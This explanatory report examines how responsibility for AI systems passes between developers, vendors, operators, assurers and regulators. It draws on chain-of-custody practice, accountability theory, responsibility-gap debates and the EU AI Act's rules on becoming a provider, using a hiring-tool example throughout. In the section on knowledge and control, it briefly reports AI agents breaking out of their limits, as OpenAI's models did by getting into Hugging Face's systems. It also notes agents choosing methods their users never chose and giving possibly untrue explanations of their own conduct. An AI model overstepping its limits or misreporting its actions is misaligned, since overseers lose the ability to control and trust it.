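# Who answers for an advanced AI system: responsibility from developer to affected citizen

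## What does it mean to trace responsibility for an AI system?

An artificial intelligence (AI) system usually passes through several organisations before it reaches the people it affects. One company trains a model, another builds a product on it, a third uses the product, and other bodies test or regulate the result. Each is a custodian, meaning that it controls the system at some stage or has a duty to check it. Tracing responsibility means working backwards from an outcome, such as a refused loan or a wrong diagnosis, to find out who held the system, what each holder did to it, and who must now answer for the outcome. Identifying the holders and what they did resembles the "chain of custody" work of police evidence rooms and timber certifiers. Deciding who must answer belongs to the theory of accountability, which political scientists developed with governments in mind.

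### A hiring tool and its parties

A model is the trained component of an AI system, a very large file of numbers (its "weights") that software uses to turn an input into an output. General-purpose models, such as the language models behind chatbots, can go into many products. A system is the whole product that somebody uses, including the model and the instructions, databases, filters and screens around it. The EU's AI Act gives separate duties to the companies responsible for models and those responsible for systems, and *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) gives a practical reason for doing so. Some faults, such as a tendency to reproduce sensitive training data, are easier to fix once in the model than again in every product. Other faults exist only in the system, such as a fault in the cut-off score that a hiring product uses to reject applicants.

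Suppose a large retailer uses such a system to sort job applications, and it rejects one applicant. Six parties have a part in the story:

- The model developer controls the training and the weights, and knows the model's general weaknesses but not what every customer does with it.
- The vendor that builds the hiring tool, an "integrator", controls the instructions and scoring rules around the model, and knows its own design but only as much about the model as the developer discloses.
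- The retailer, the tool's "operator", controls whether to use it, where to set the cut-off and whether a person looks at the rejections, and knows its jobs and its applicants but little about how a score comes about.
- The assurer, a body that examines the tool and states how far others can rely on the claims made for it, controls its own tests and the wording of its opinion, and knows what its access lets it see.
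- The regulator controls inspections and penalties within its legal powers, and knows what companies file, what complainants report and what it thinks to ask for.
- The rejected applicant controls her application and any complaint she makes, and knows that the answer was no, though perhaps not that software scored her.

Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, find the same pattern in AI supply chains generally. No one has the full picture. Developers know how their models fail, users know what is at stake when that happens, and the often smaller firms in between customise them.

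### Chain of custody

In a criminal investigation, the chain of custody is a chronological log of every transfer, handling and storage of an item of evidence, from its collection to its return or destruction. The *Evidence Management Steering Committee Report* (2025), from a committee convened by the US standards agency NIST, says each entry identifies the holder, place, date and time. NIST's glossary entry *chain of custody* adds the purpose of the transfer. The log lets a prosecutor show that the knife in court is the one found on the kitchen floor and that nobody has interfered with it since. It also names past holders, whom a court can summon to testify, as D'Anna, Puntarello and colleagues (2023) note in *The Chain of Custody in the Era of Modern Forensics*. If the log has a gap, the judge may refuse the evidence.

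American courts were less strict in the mid-1900s, when many judges thought the custody log unnecessary if a witness could identify the object, according to *Recommendations for procedures related to the evidence chain of custody*, a paper on forensic anthropology in Brazil. The paper attributes much of the later attention to chain of custody to the murder case against the former football player O. J. Simpson, in which investigators had ignored several custody procedures.

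Forensic practice also has rules for evidence taken from other evidence. When a laboratory takes a swab from a stained shirt, the swab counts as a "subsample", and NIST's committee wants it to have its own packaging, marking and chain of custody. A break in the shirt's chain can make the swab inadmissible too. Anyone can alter a digital file without leaving a visible mark, so investigators compute a hash, a short string derived from the file's contents that changes if the contents change. *Practical Aspects of Computer-Related Crime and Digital Forensics*, a college textbook, presents this as a standard way to verify that evidence has not changed.

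Certified supply chains use the same phrase for something looser. The international standard ISO 22095, which appeared in Britain as BSI's *Chain of custody* (2020), defines it as the process of transferring, monitoring and controlling inputs, outputs and the information about them at each step. What the process protects is a "specified characteristic", for example that some sugar is organic. Adrian Henriques, who led the project, set out the standard's five models for BSI (2020), from the strongest to the weakest. With organic sugar they look like this:

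1. Identity preserved: the sugar stays traceable to a single point of origin until sale.
2. Segregated: organic sugar from several farms may mix, but ordinary sugar stays out.
3. Controlled blending: a producer mixes organic and ordinary sugar under defined rules.
4. Mass balance: the two mix freely, and accounts of the quantities keep the claims right on average.
5. Book and claim: the producer registers a quantity of organic sugar and a buyer somewhere else claims it, whatever is physically in the buyer's bag.

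A supply chain that uses several of these can be described only by the weakest. ISO (2020) also warns that a chain of custody cannot on its own support a claim about a product. For example, it can establish that sugar came from a particular farm, but an inspector has to determine whether the farm was organic.

### Where the comparison with AI holds, and where it fails

The comparison works best where one team passes finished work to another with documentation. *A Security-Oriented Lifecycle Model for Large Language Model Systems* (2026) identifies three such hand-overs. At the first, the people who prepared the data should give the people who will train the model records of where the data came from, what consent covers it and what biases it has. No outside body checks that these records are complete before training starts, and later testing cannot fully make up for what is missing. At the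 second, the developer releases the model with its technical documentation, and any gaps are passed on to everyone downstream, a problem forensic laboratories also face.

Mass balance also has a counterpart in AI training. ISO's *Chain of custody* (2026), a new part of the standard, recommends that model where producers can no longer tell which outputs came from which inputs. Millions of documents go into training, and usually nobody can identify the ones behind a particular answer, so an honest record lists only what went in and in what quantities.

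A detective who signs an evidence bag over to the laboratory no longer has it, but a developer that gives a vendor its model still has the model, and a thousand other customers may have it too. An exhibit's log records a single sequence of transfers, while a model's log would need a branch for every copy and every adapted version. The closest equivalent in forensic practice is the rule for subsamples. A hash can prove that two copies match, but it can't be used to find out how many copies exist or who has them.

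Several organisations also hold an AI system at the same time. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) describes a product built on somebody else's model as a stack of layers, from the computers it runs on to the records of its conduct, with different parties holding rights in different layers. On the day of the rejection, the developer has the weights, the vendor has the scoring rules and the retailer has the cut-off. The paper argues that registering a downstream company as owner of the whole does not by itself make that company responsible for layers it cannot control. That seems right, so a list of owners, which would be enough for an evidence room, does little to establish who is responsible for an AI system.

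A forensic log exists to show that an object has stayed the same, but AI companies are constantly improving their products. *Allocating accountability in AI supply chains* (Brown, 2023), an explainer for the Ada Lovelace Institute, counts the speed of this change among the main differences between AI and other technology supply chains, because it makes a model's features hard even to specify. The vendor may rewrite an instruction, or the developer may swap in a newer version. Reed and colleagues, citing earlier work, add that agents, AI systems that plan and carry out tasks on their own, may drift further as their interactions accumulate. To be useful to the rejected applicant, a record would therefore have to show which version scored her, under which settings and on which day.

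Often the developer never hands the model over. Brown separates systems that a company builds in-house, systems that a supplier builds or adapts for a customer, and systems that call another company's model through an application programming interface (API), an online connection between programs. If the hiring tool works through an API, the vendor's software sends the application to the developer's computers and receives an answer, while the model's weights stay with the developer. The developer can alter, restrict or switch off the model at any time, so it remains a custodian whenever the tool is used, long after the vendor has sold it. ISO 22095 offers little help here because its scope excludes services as final outputs.

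Even the starting point is open to dispute. D'Anna and colleagues observe that a forensic chain needs an agreed beginning and end, and that breaks outside that period do not count. *The Conscience Fallacy* (2026) praises EU rules for following an action from provider to deployer to human overseer, but argues that they begin too late. They do not trace responsibility back into the model, so they miss the many contributors whose judgments went into it. The objection has force, but a chain that began with everyone who wrote a training document would be useless. For the hiring tool, the developer's choice of data and training methods is a more workable place to start.

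### Accountability

Even if a perfect log showed the applicant who held the system, nobody would owe her, or anyone acting for her, an explanation. The log would not provide accountability, a word now used for almost any virtue in an institution. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, the Dutch public administration scholar Mark Bovens (2007) defines it narrowly enough to check for, as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor has an obligation to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgment, and the actor may face consequences.

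Each part excludes something that often passes for accountability. If the retailer publishes a web page about its hiring software, that is transparency, which can help a forum but doesn't require one to examine the retailer's conduct. If the vendor consults job-seekers while designing the tool, that is participation, because it happens before the conduct to be accounted for. If the developer's contract forbids certain uses, that is control, a wider category that includes orders and incentives under which no one has to justify their conduct. A voluntary audit can qualify, since Bovens allows an obligation to be informal or self-imposed, but the actor must still feel bound by it and face possible consequences, good or bad, from the verdict.

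Scholars disagree about the last condition. Bovens requires possible consequences because without them an actor is merely supplying information, while some scholars think that reporting, justifying and debating are enough. He avoids the word "sanctions" because forums also reward, and because an ombudsman with no power to punish can be very effective in securing redress. The forum need not impose the consequence itself. For example, an audit office exposes waste, and parliament then puts pressure on the minister. Similarly, an assurer's report on the hiring tool could form part of an accountability relation if a regulator or a customer were prepared to act on it.

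Bovens had public bodies in mind, and his forums include parliaments, courts, inspectors, professional bodies and, more doubtfully, interest groups. The scheme also fits companies fairly well. The retailer can question the vendor under their contract, and a court can question the retailer, so the retailer is a forum in one relation and an actor in the other, much as a minister questions civil servants and answers to parliament. The analogy is weaker for the applicant. She has no contract with the developer or the vendor, and she has not delegated power to anyone in the way that voters delegate it to ministers. Working out which of several contributors should come before the forum is a separate difficulty, which Bovens and others call the problem of many hands.

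Accountability is easy to confuse with three related ideas. Suppose the hiring tool marks down anyone with a gap in employment, and the applicant spent a year caring for a parent.

Causal responsibility concerns what brought the result about. The training data, the vendor's scoring rule and the retailer's cut-off may all have contributed, and a change in any one of them might have saved her application.

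Moral blame usually also requires that somebody could have foreseen the harm and acted otherwise. Reed and colleagues cite the legal scholar Andrew Selbst's view that many AI errors are unforeseeable unless the system is transparent or explainable. When an error is unforeseeable, the resulting harm may have several causes but nobody to blame.

Legal liability is what the law imposes on a given set of facts, and it can be narrower or wider than blame. Reed and colleagues point out that responsibility for a failed machine generally depends on which risks were foreseeable and what precautions were taken against them. Strict liability, which EU law now extends to makers of defective software, can require a company to pay even if it did nothing wrong.

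An actor can owe an account without any of the three. The retailer may have to explain the rejection to a regulator and satisfy it that the decision was sound. The ideas are still connected in the forum, because accountability involves establishing the facts and assigning causality, among other things, according to Johan Olsen, quoted in *An Interactionist View of Accountability*. Often nobody knows who caused what until somebody with the power to demand answers has questioned those involved.

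### NTIA's accountability chain

The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a US agency, made an early official attempt to apply these ideas to AI. It asked for comments in April 2023 and received more than 1,400, about 1,250 of them from individuals. The agency's response, *Artificial Intelligence Accountability Policy Report* (Goodman, 2024), presents accountability as a chain with three links. The first is information, meaning documentation, disclosures and access to the system. Information feeds evaluations, which include audits and red-teaming, in which testers try to make a system misbehave. Evaluations feed consequences, through liability, regulation or the market.

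For the hiring tool, the developer and the vendor would document their work, an assurer would test the tool for bias, and a bad result would expose somebody to a lawsuit, a penalty or lost customers. This order makes sense because a court or regulator has little to judge without information. But the chain is vaguer than Bovens's test about the forum, because it doesn't give any particular body the job of demanding an explanation from the retailer. The report also covers documentation and testing much more fully than consequences, which NTIA's chapter *Using Accountability Inputs* (2024) treats only briefly.

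Commenters disagreed about who should bear the most responsibility. Some said developers, because they make the critical early decisions and have privileged knowledge. The Center for Data Innovation wanted regulators to concentrate on operators, arguing that they make the decisions that matter most to society. NTIA's chapter *Ensure Accountability Across the AI Lifecycle and Value Chain* (2024) takes neither side. It notes that a company that fine-tunes a model (trains it further for its own purposes) also becomes a developer, and it calls for information to flow both ways, with intended uses passed downstream and actual effects reported back up. In the example, a retailer that noticed carers disappearing from its shortlists would have to tell the vendor, and the vendor would have to tell the developer.

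The report was advisory and made eight recommendations to the federal government, including required independent evaluations for some high-risk systems. Werner (2024) acknowledged in a March 2026 update to *National Report Emphasizes Accountability in AI Applications* that the Trump administration has since taken AI policy in a different direction. The three-link chain is still useful for identifying what an accountability scheme lacks. NTIA did not say how to divide responsibility among the companies involved, only that the question would need attention elsewhere.

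## Why does responsibility get lost between organisations?

It is hard to divide responsibility for the hiring tool according to what each company did. Even inside a single organisation, it is often difficult to establish who did what, and AI supply chains add problems of their own.

### Many hands

The American political theorist Dennis Thompson named "the problem of many hands" in a 1980 article about government officials. So many officials contribute to a policy that critics struggle to identify any one of them as responsible for it. Thompson preferred to judge each official by their own contribution, allowing for what they could have known and how free they were to refuse. He rejected blaming whoever is at the top, which can punish people for decisions they never saw, and blaming the whole department, which lets everyone in it avoid responsibility.

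The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied the idea to software in 1996. *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains* (Cobbe, Veale and Singh, 2023) recounts her argument that programs are usually written by teams and may contain components that somebody else wrote. She also noticed that vendors insisted on property rights in software while disclaiming liability for anything it did, which left a "vacuum" of accountability.

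If a bank miscalculates a customer's mortgage, she doesn't need to know which programmer made the mistake, because the bank answers for all its programmers. An AI supply chain spans several organisations, and there may be none that answers for all the others.

### Suppliers beyond the horizon

Cobbe and colleagues start from a change in how companies make software. A vendor used to assemble components into a finished product and sell it. Now it often rents components that other companies keep running, so each company controls its own part and depends on the others'. Their example is a home thermostat that uses data from a national weather service, which gets its data from other people's thermometers.

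The companies in such a chain depend on one another and can together produce a result they never agreed on. Suppose the model in the hiring tool gives a slightly lower rating to a CV with a missing year, the vendor's rules double the weight of that rating, and the retailer's cut-off removes the bottom half of the list. Carers with a missing year disappear from the shortlist, though nobody decided that they should. A biased service also passes its bias to every product that relies on it, and components that work well in their own tests may still fail in combination. The company that first notices something odd may be unable to tell where in the chain it began.

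The links between organisations also change. Cobbe and colleagues describe a video system that detects a face, sends it to a second company's service for identification and, depending on who it is, alerts a third. Which companies are involved depends on what the camera saw, so the full chain may only become clear afterwards. Suppliers also change their terms and withdraw services.

The third difficulty is what Cobbe and colleagues call the "accountability horizon", the point in the chain beyond which a company cannot see. A company generally knows whom it deals with directly, and perhaps whom those companies deal with, but little beyond that. This undermines risk assessment, which requires knowing both how a model was made and what people use it for, and often no one company knows enough about both. It also undermines record-keeping, because a company can't tell what to record if it doesn't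 know who may later demand an account from it.

The paper is conceptual and does not measure how far along the chain real companies can see. The horizon is also less of an obstacle to an investigator than to the companies. The retailer knows the vendor and the vendor knows the developer, so someone with the power to question each in turn could follow the whole chain even if no company in it could. That should work for the hiring tool, which rests on a few lasting contracts. Cobbe and colleagues accept that relations between pairs of companies often persist while the wider chain changes. Questioning each company in turn would work much less well for the video system, unless somebody had logged where the data went.

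A review on Jotwell, where legal scholars discuss each other's work, goes further than the paper and suggests that it may be impossible to identify even which combination of companies caused a given output. That will be true in some cases, but the review also mentions legal tools designed for similar problems. Under joint and several liability, for example, a claimant can recover the full amount from any one of the liable parties without first working out each one's share.

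Unequal bargaining power seems harder to get around. A small vendor may depend entirely on one model provider that has thousands of other customers and offers its contract on a take-it-or-leave-it basis, so the vendor is badly placed to demand information. The vacuum Nissenbaum described has, if anything, grown. In the 1990s a software company lost most of its control once the customer had the disc, whereas a provider that runs its model as a service keeps control after the sale. Cobbe and colleagues find that providers still use their contracts to disclaim responsibility for what happens.

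### A map of who supplies whom

There was little systematic data on these relationships in 2023. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, November 2026) presents a large public dataset of them. The researchers began with 36 providers of large models, including OpenAI, Alibaba and Mistral. For each month since November 2022, their software searched Google for each provider's name together with words such as "partnership" or "acquisition". A language model then extracted the relationships it found in the pages, recording the two parties, the type of tie and its direction. The dataset draws on more than 13,000 documents and, after cleaning, contains 4,520 organisations and 37,472 ties. When the researchers checked 50 relationships by hand, 45 matched their sources on every point, four could no longer be checked against their sources, and one was wrong about whether a deal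 was final.

The map gives some idea of how many organisations depend on the largest suppliers. Google, Amazon and the chip designer NVIDIA each have just over 1,000 organisations within two steps downstream, counting only supply ties. Cobbe and colleagues think a company can see only about two steps along the chain. The chains also run through intermediaries. According to one entry, ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, obtained OpenAI's models through a licence from Microsoft's cloud service, so an investigator who asked ByteDance about its supplier might well hear about Microsoft first.

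Cen and colleagues measured concentration by squaring each company's share of all the ties and adding up the results, a standard calculation called the Herfindahl-Hirschman index. Dividing 1 by the index gives the number of equal-sized companies that would produce the same concentration. If one company had half the ties and two others had a quarter each, the index would be 0.375, equivalent to about 2.7 equal-sized companies.

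| Part of the network | Companies | Share of ties held by the top 10% | Equivalent number of equal companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ties | 3,677 | 80% | 51 |
| Chips and computing | 740 | 86% | 18 |
| Models | 1,204 | 85% | 28 |
| Data | 559 | 71% | 38 |

Some of this concentration comes from the method. A search for news about 36 companies will inevitably find many ties to those companies, and Cen and colleagues acknowledge that their rankings are skewed towards them. But they count reported relationships, and they think a measure based on revenue would probably show more concentration. They also report that concentration is rising, but their evidence is mixed. They report that the equivalent number of equal companies rose over the same period, which means that ties are spreading out.

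Concentration can make a harm easier to trace, because many chains lead back to the same few companies, which are easy to find and have lawyers who respond to enquiries. The ties between these companies also seem fairly durable. Microsoft and OpenAI appear together in all 48 months of the data, so the constant shifting that Cobbe and colleagues describe may be less pronounced among the largest companies.

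The lower part of the chain is much harder to see. A hiring vendor with forty staff would probably be missing from the map, because the cleaning removed every organisation that appeared fewer than three times. About 80% of the remaining ties rest on a single document, and where there are several, they can conflict. For example, reports from February 2026 put NVIDIA's planned investment in OpenAI anywhere from roughly $20 billion to as much as $100 billion. A public announcement can only establish that two companies had a deal. The rejected applicant needs to know whether a particular model played a part in the decision, and somebody would need the companies' own records to find out.

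### Knowledge and control

Even if an investigator gets those records, there may be no company that fits the description of a responsible party. Reed and colleagues argue that regulation assumes a company can predict the risks of what it does, take measures against them and explain any failure. They cite the legal scholars Henry Fraser and Nicolas Suzor, who hold that accountability only makes sense if the responsible party has both knowledge and control. In an AI supply chain, knowledge and control tend to belong to different organisations.

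Reed and colleagues give three reasons why the company using a system may not know its risks. Suppliers may keep what they know confidential, or they may not know about the risk themselves. The risk may also come from the way several components interact, in which case it won't appear until somebody uses the system. The combination can fail even if every company made choices that were reasonable on their own terms.

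AI agents make the separation worse. Reed and colleagues distinguish "goal autonomy", which stays with the human user, from "solution autonomy", which the user gives to the agent. Suppose the retailer replaces its scoring tool with an agent and asks it for a shortlist of twenty people by Friday. The agent might search the applicants' social media accounts, or pass some of the work to another agent that the retailer has never heard of. The retailer chose the goal but may only learn about the method afterwards, if at all. At the extreme, an agent may break out of its limits, as OpenAI's models did in July 2026 when they got into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company.

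Companies also have an incentive not to monitor carefully, because monitoring produces evidence that they knew about a problem. A company that monitors very little can plausibly plead ignorance. Reed and colleagues expect companies to prefer not to know about a problem when they would learn of it too late to prevent harm but early enough to be held responsible.

One objection is that employers have always answered for staff whose minds they can't read. Reed and colleagues reply that agents are less predictable than people because they imitate causal reasoning without really doing it, may have a very different appetite for risk from their user's, and give explanations of their own conduct that may be untrue. That is a good reason to expect more surprises, but it doesn't show that the user shouldn't answer for them.

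Some of the paper's own examples point the other way. The Dutch tax authority used an automated scoring system that wrongly marked thousands of benefit applicants from minorities as suspected of fraud. It argued that it hadn't broken the rules on discriminatory profiling, because no human had decided to discriminate. The Dutch data protection authority rejected this and held that an organisation that uses such a system is responsible for its output. Data protection law demands certain outcomes, and on paper what the organisation knew makes little difference. Reed and colleagues accept this but point out that regulators soften such rules in practice, often treating companies leniently if they followed official guidance. Enforcement then depends on whether the company took proper precautions, so what it could have known matters again. Their diagnosis therefore applies most clearly to rules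 about reasonable care, and less to strict rules that regulators enforce strictly, and it also explains why they want regulation to reach suppliers as well as users.

### Responsibility gaps

Since Andreas Matthias introduced the term "responsibility gap" in 2004, philosophers have debated whether sometimes nobody is responsible at all. People usually trace a machine's errors to its designer or operator, who control how it works. Matthias argued that this doesn't work for machines that change their own rules as they learn. Champagne (2025), in *"Responsibility" Plus "Gap" Equals "Problem"*, quotes his example of a lift system that learns to reduce waiting times. The manufacturer may be able to prove that the lifts will eventually settle on good behaviour, but it can't predict what a lift will do in a given situation. Fair blame requires some ability to predict and control, so nobody can fairly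 be blamed. *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* restates the resulting dilemma as society's choice between accepting harms for which no one is responsible and doing without the machines.

The lift example is weaker than it first looks, because blame depends on whether the kind of harm was foreseeable, and it can be foreseeable even when the machine's exact behaviour is not. The manufacturer can't predict which floor a lift will wait at, but it can foresee that a lift might move with its doors open, and fit a device that prevents it. Similarly, the hiring vendor can't predict an individual applicant's score, but it can foresee that a tool trained on past hiring decisions might mark down carers, and test for that.

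Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (2021), argue that the gap is really a set of problems. With the hiring tool they would look like this:

- A culpability gap: nobody can fairly take the blame for the rejection.
- A moral accountability gap: the recruiter who used the tool can't understand or explain why it gave the applicant a low score.
- A public accountability gap: a city council uses the same tool, and citizens can't get an explanation from the officials who are supposed to answer to them.
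- An active responsibility gap: the engineers and managers don't know, or don't feel, that preventing this kind of harm is their job.

Distinguishing several gaps is more useful than treating them as one, because closing one can leave another open. For example, a law that made the retailer compensate every wrongly rejected applicant would settle who pays, but the recruiter would still be unable to tell applicants why they were rejected.

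Others, such as Daniel Tigard in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021), think the alarm is misplaced. Tigard regards moral responsibility as a flexible practice that can stretch to cover new technology. He is probably right that people can adapt their ideas of responsibility, as they did for companies. But the applicant needs an answer from somebody in particular, and knowing that the practice is flexible doesn't help her work out whom to ask.

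In *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps*, Königs (2022) argues that a responsibility gap can arise only where everyone took proper care. He imagines an engineer who sends out a self-driving vehicle that she can neither control nor predict, having made no effort to reduce the risks. If it injures bystanders, she is clearly to blame, however autonomous the vehicle was. The same goes for anyone who acts recklessly or means harm. Königs doesn't rule gaps out, but he thinks nobody has properly described a case where one arises despite proper care. Even if gaps do exist, he sees little reason to worry that they will encourage carelessness, because careless people remain open to blame, claims for damages and punishment.

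Champagne replies that a harmless responsibility gap is a contradiction, like a calamity that bothers no one. This is mostly an argument about words, because Königs could call it an absence of blame instead and keep his position. Champagne's better argument is that no one can take precautions against a truly autonomous machine, since its maker can't control what it decides. But he means autonomy in a strict sense, close to free will, and he admits that nobody has yet built such a robot. Königs therefore has the stronger argument about the systems that companies sell now.

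Königs, however, deliberately has one engineer design, build and operate the vehicle, to set aside the problem of many hands. The case he finds so elusive is easier to imagine among several companies. Reed and colleagues describe this case, in which each company acts reasonably but the combination does harm. By Königs's definition, it might not even count as a responsibility gap, because the cause is the number of companies involved and not the machine's autonomy. More often, probably, somebody was careless and no outsider can find out who. A philosopher would say that responsibility exists in that case but is hidden, which doesn't help the applicant much.

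### The nearest human

When the right party is hard to find, people can blame the wrong one. *From liability gaps to liability overlaps*, a paper on AI and other complex technologies, counts this as a separate type of liability gap and suggests that the wrong party may be the nearest human operator. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In Elish's analogy, a human operator with limited control over an automated system takes the moral and legal blame when it fails, which protects the technology and the company behind it.

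The best-known candidate is Rafaela Vasquez, the safety driver of an Uber test car that killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, on the night of 18 March 2018. The car was driving itself when it struck Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across the road. The US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents but does not assign legal liability, concluded in 2019 that the probable cause was Vasquez's failure to watch the road because she was looking at her phone.

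The board also found many failings at Uber. The software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact but never classified her as a pedestrian. The car's built-in emergency braking did not operate while Uber's software was driving. Uber had cut the crew from two people to one, had inadequate procedures for assessing safety risks, and did too little to check that its drivers were paying attention. The board criticised Arizona's oversight of the tests as well.

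The legal consequences were much more lopsided. Uber settled with members of Herzberg's family within two weeks. In March 2019 the prosecutor reviewing the case found no basis for holding the company criminally liable. A grand jury charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in 2020, and in July 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years of supervised probation.

Vasquez only partly fits Elish's idea. Her job was to watch the road from the driving seat, and the Tempe police concluded that the crash would not have happened if she had been doing it. But people's attention drifts when they supervise a machine that nearly always works, and Uber's safety plan depended on one person staying attentive. The crash also did not leave the kind of responsibility gap Matthias feared, because investigators found carelessness at several levels and described it in detail. Even so, only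 Vasquez got a criminal record.

The hiring tool involves someone in a similar position. Many companies would have a recruiter approve the rejections, perhaps several hundred a day, with a few seconds for each. Reed and colleagues warn that people in this role may stop using their own judgment and approve whatever the software suggests. If the rejected carer complains, the recruiter's name will be on the decision.

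## When does legal responsibility pass from one organisation to the next?

The recruiter who approves several hundred rejections a day didn't train the model, write the scoring rules or choose the tool. Lawmakers can spare people in her position some of the blame by deciding in advance which company is responsible for each part of a system, and what happens when another company changes it. The EU's AI Act is the most fully developed attempt. It assigns duties by role, and a company can take on a new role by what it does to a system, sometimes without noticing.

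### Four roles

The Act's strictest duties apply to high-risk systems, and the European Commission's *AI Act* page gives CV-sorting software as an example. Suppose the vendor of the hiring tool is American, a Dutch firm brings the tool into the EU, and a reseller in Lyon supplies it to the retailer. Articles 16, 23, 24 and 26 of the Act set different duties for the vendor, the Dutch firm, the reseller and the retailer, respectively.

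| Role in the Act | In the example | Main duties for a high-risk system |
|---|---|---|
| Provider | The vendor | Manage the risks and the quality of the data; write the technical documentation and instructions; design the tool so that people can oversee it; complete a conformity assessment before sale; register the tool; correct faults afterwards |
| Importer | The Dutch firm | Check that the vendor has completed the assessment and documentation and has appointed a representative in the EU; add its own name; hold back a tool that it has reason to think breaks the rules |
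| Distributor | The reseller | Check that the tool carries the conformity mark and comes with its declaration and instructions; hold back or help to withdraw a faulty tool |
| Deployer | The retailer | Follow the instructions; give oversight to trained people with the authority to act; use suitable input data where it controls the data; monitor the tool and report problems |

The importer and the distributor mostly check that the right documents exist, and neither has to test whether the tool treats carers fairly. The retailer has more duties, but they depend heavily on the vendor's instructions, so it matters a lot who counts as the provider. Under the definitions collected in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 25*, the provider is whoever develops a system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name.

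The developer of the underlying model has separate duties. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, it must document a general-purpose model for the authorities and for companies that build on it. The documents for companies cover the model's intended tasks, acceptable uses, technical requirements and training data. Developers of models under free and open-source licences can be exempt from both documentation duties, unless the model poses "systemic risk", the Act's term for the large-scale dangers of the most capable models.

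### Becoming the provider

The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25* gives the rules for passing responsibility along, as amended in July 2026. A distributor, importer, deployer or any other third party becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it does one of these things:

1. It puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market or in use.
2. It makes a substantial modification to such a system, which remains high-risk.
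3. It changes the intended purpose of a system that was not high-risk, so that the system becomes high-risk.

If the retailer rebranded the hiring tool and supplied it to its franchisees, it would take on the vendor's duties even if it changed none of the code. Under the Act, a contract can allocate the duties differently in cases of rebranding, but not in cases of modification or a new purpose.

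The vendor then stops being the provider of that specific system, though presumably not of the copies its other customers use. It must also help the new provider. The Act already required cooperation, information and reasonable technical access, and the amendment specifies that these include enough technical documentation to assess compliance, a warning about known limitations and failure modes, and targeted access for testing. This partly meets a criticism in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) that nobody had settled how far the help must go. Daniel Schnurr, a professor of information systems, wrote the paper for CERRE, a Brussels think tank whose members include regulators and companies, shortly before the EU formally adopted the amendment.

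The duty covers only failure modes that the vendor knows about, so a vendor that never tested how its tool treats gaps in employment has nothing to disclose about them. A vendor can also invoke trade secrets, which the Act protects during the hand-over. Schnurr finds no clear duty on a company that modifies a system to tell the original provider, so the vendor may first learn that its position has changed when someone asks for the documents.

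A provider can avoid having to hand over documentation by clearly specifying that customers must not change its system into a high-risk one. This exception seems to apply only when a change of purpose makes a system high-risk. The hiring vendor's tool is already high-risk, so the vendor probably couldn't rely on the exception. The company behind a general office chatbot could rely on it by stating in its terms that the chatbot is not for recruitment or any other high-risk use. A firm that built a hiring tool on the chatbot anyway would become the provider and have no right to the documentation under this rule.

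The firm building the hiring tool might have a right to help under another rule. This rule requires the provider of a high-risk system and anyone who supplies a model, tool or component for it to set out in a written agreement what information, access and assistance the provider will get. It exempts suppliers of openly licensed components, unless the component is a general-purpose model. It has no exemption for suppliers who have forbidden high-risk uses. Schnurr thinks it unclear whether they still owe help, though from the wording they seem to. But a company that has banned the use of its product for recruitment is unlikely to sign an agreement to support that use, and the firm would do better to find another supplier.

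### Changing the hiring tool

A conformity assessment is the check, before sale, that an AI system meets the high-risk requirements. A substantial modification is a change that was not foreseen or planned in that initial assessment, and that either affects the system's compliance with the requirements or alters the purpose for which it was assessed. Such a change makes the system legally new, so it needs a new assessment.

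Schnurr applies the definition to a retailer much like the one in the running example. Its tool has passed an assessment for ranking candidates for entry-level shop jobs. The human resources (HR) department then starts using it to evaluate existing staff for promotion, feeds in attendance records and performance reviews, and adds a feature that analyses video recordings of candidates. Schnurr considers these changes likely to be a substantial modification if they were not foreseen in the assessment, in which case the retailer would become the provider.

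He also describes milder changes, and leaves open whether they pass responsibility to the retailer. In one, the retailer keeps the same code and data but uses the tool for every job it advertises, from cashier to accountant. The tool is still used for recruitment, but if the assessment covered only entry-level shop jobs, the retailer has gone beyond the assessed purpose, and on a literal reading that is enough for responsibility to pass.

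In another case, the retailer regularly retrains the model on the latest twelve months of applications, which might change how the tool treats different groups. The Act makes an exception for systems that continue to learn after sale, as long as the provider determined the changes in advance and documented them. If the vendor planned for this retraining and limited how far any group's results could move, the vendor should remain the provider while the results stay within those limits. If carers' scores fall sharply after a retraining that nobody planned for, the retailer is much more likely to become the provider.

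The retailer might instead change the scoring weights and lower the cut-off on the vendor's settings screen. The vendor can hardly call this unforeseen, because it built the controls, though an extreme setting that it never tested might be different. Or the vendor might replace the underlying model with a newer version that changes the tool's accuracy. The retailer is then using a different tool from the one it bought, and the vendor may need a new assessment, but no duties pass to anyone else because the vendor is already the provider.

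A document that the provider produces before the first sale largely determines when responsibility moves. Schnurr points out that this gives providers a strategic choice. A vendor that has its tool assessed for a wide range of uses, with regular retraining, remains responsible for more of what its customers do. If the vendor describes the tool narrowly, its customers will become providers sooner, perhaps just by doing what customers normally do. A retailer buying such a tool should check the scope of the assessment as carefully as it checks the price.

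General-purpose systems have no such document to compare against, so responsibility depends on whether somebody has changed the system's purpose. In Schnurr's clear case, a company connects to a general chat system through an API, sends it a job description and a batch of CVs, and gets back a ranked shortlist with reasons. The company becomes the provider of a high-risk system even though it has not altered the chat system.

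The answer is much less clear when a company gives all its staff a general assistant and people in HR start using it to summarise CVs and compare candidates. The Commission's draft guidance on classification helps a little. According to the law firm Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), the draft treats pointing a recruiter to relevant data as preparatory work that can fall outside the high-risk rules, but treats a specific recommendation or evaluation as decisive. Summarising CVs would then probably fall outside those rules, but ranking candidates would not. This distinction doesn't settle whether the habits of a few employees can change a product's intended purpose.

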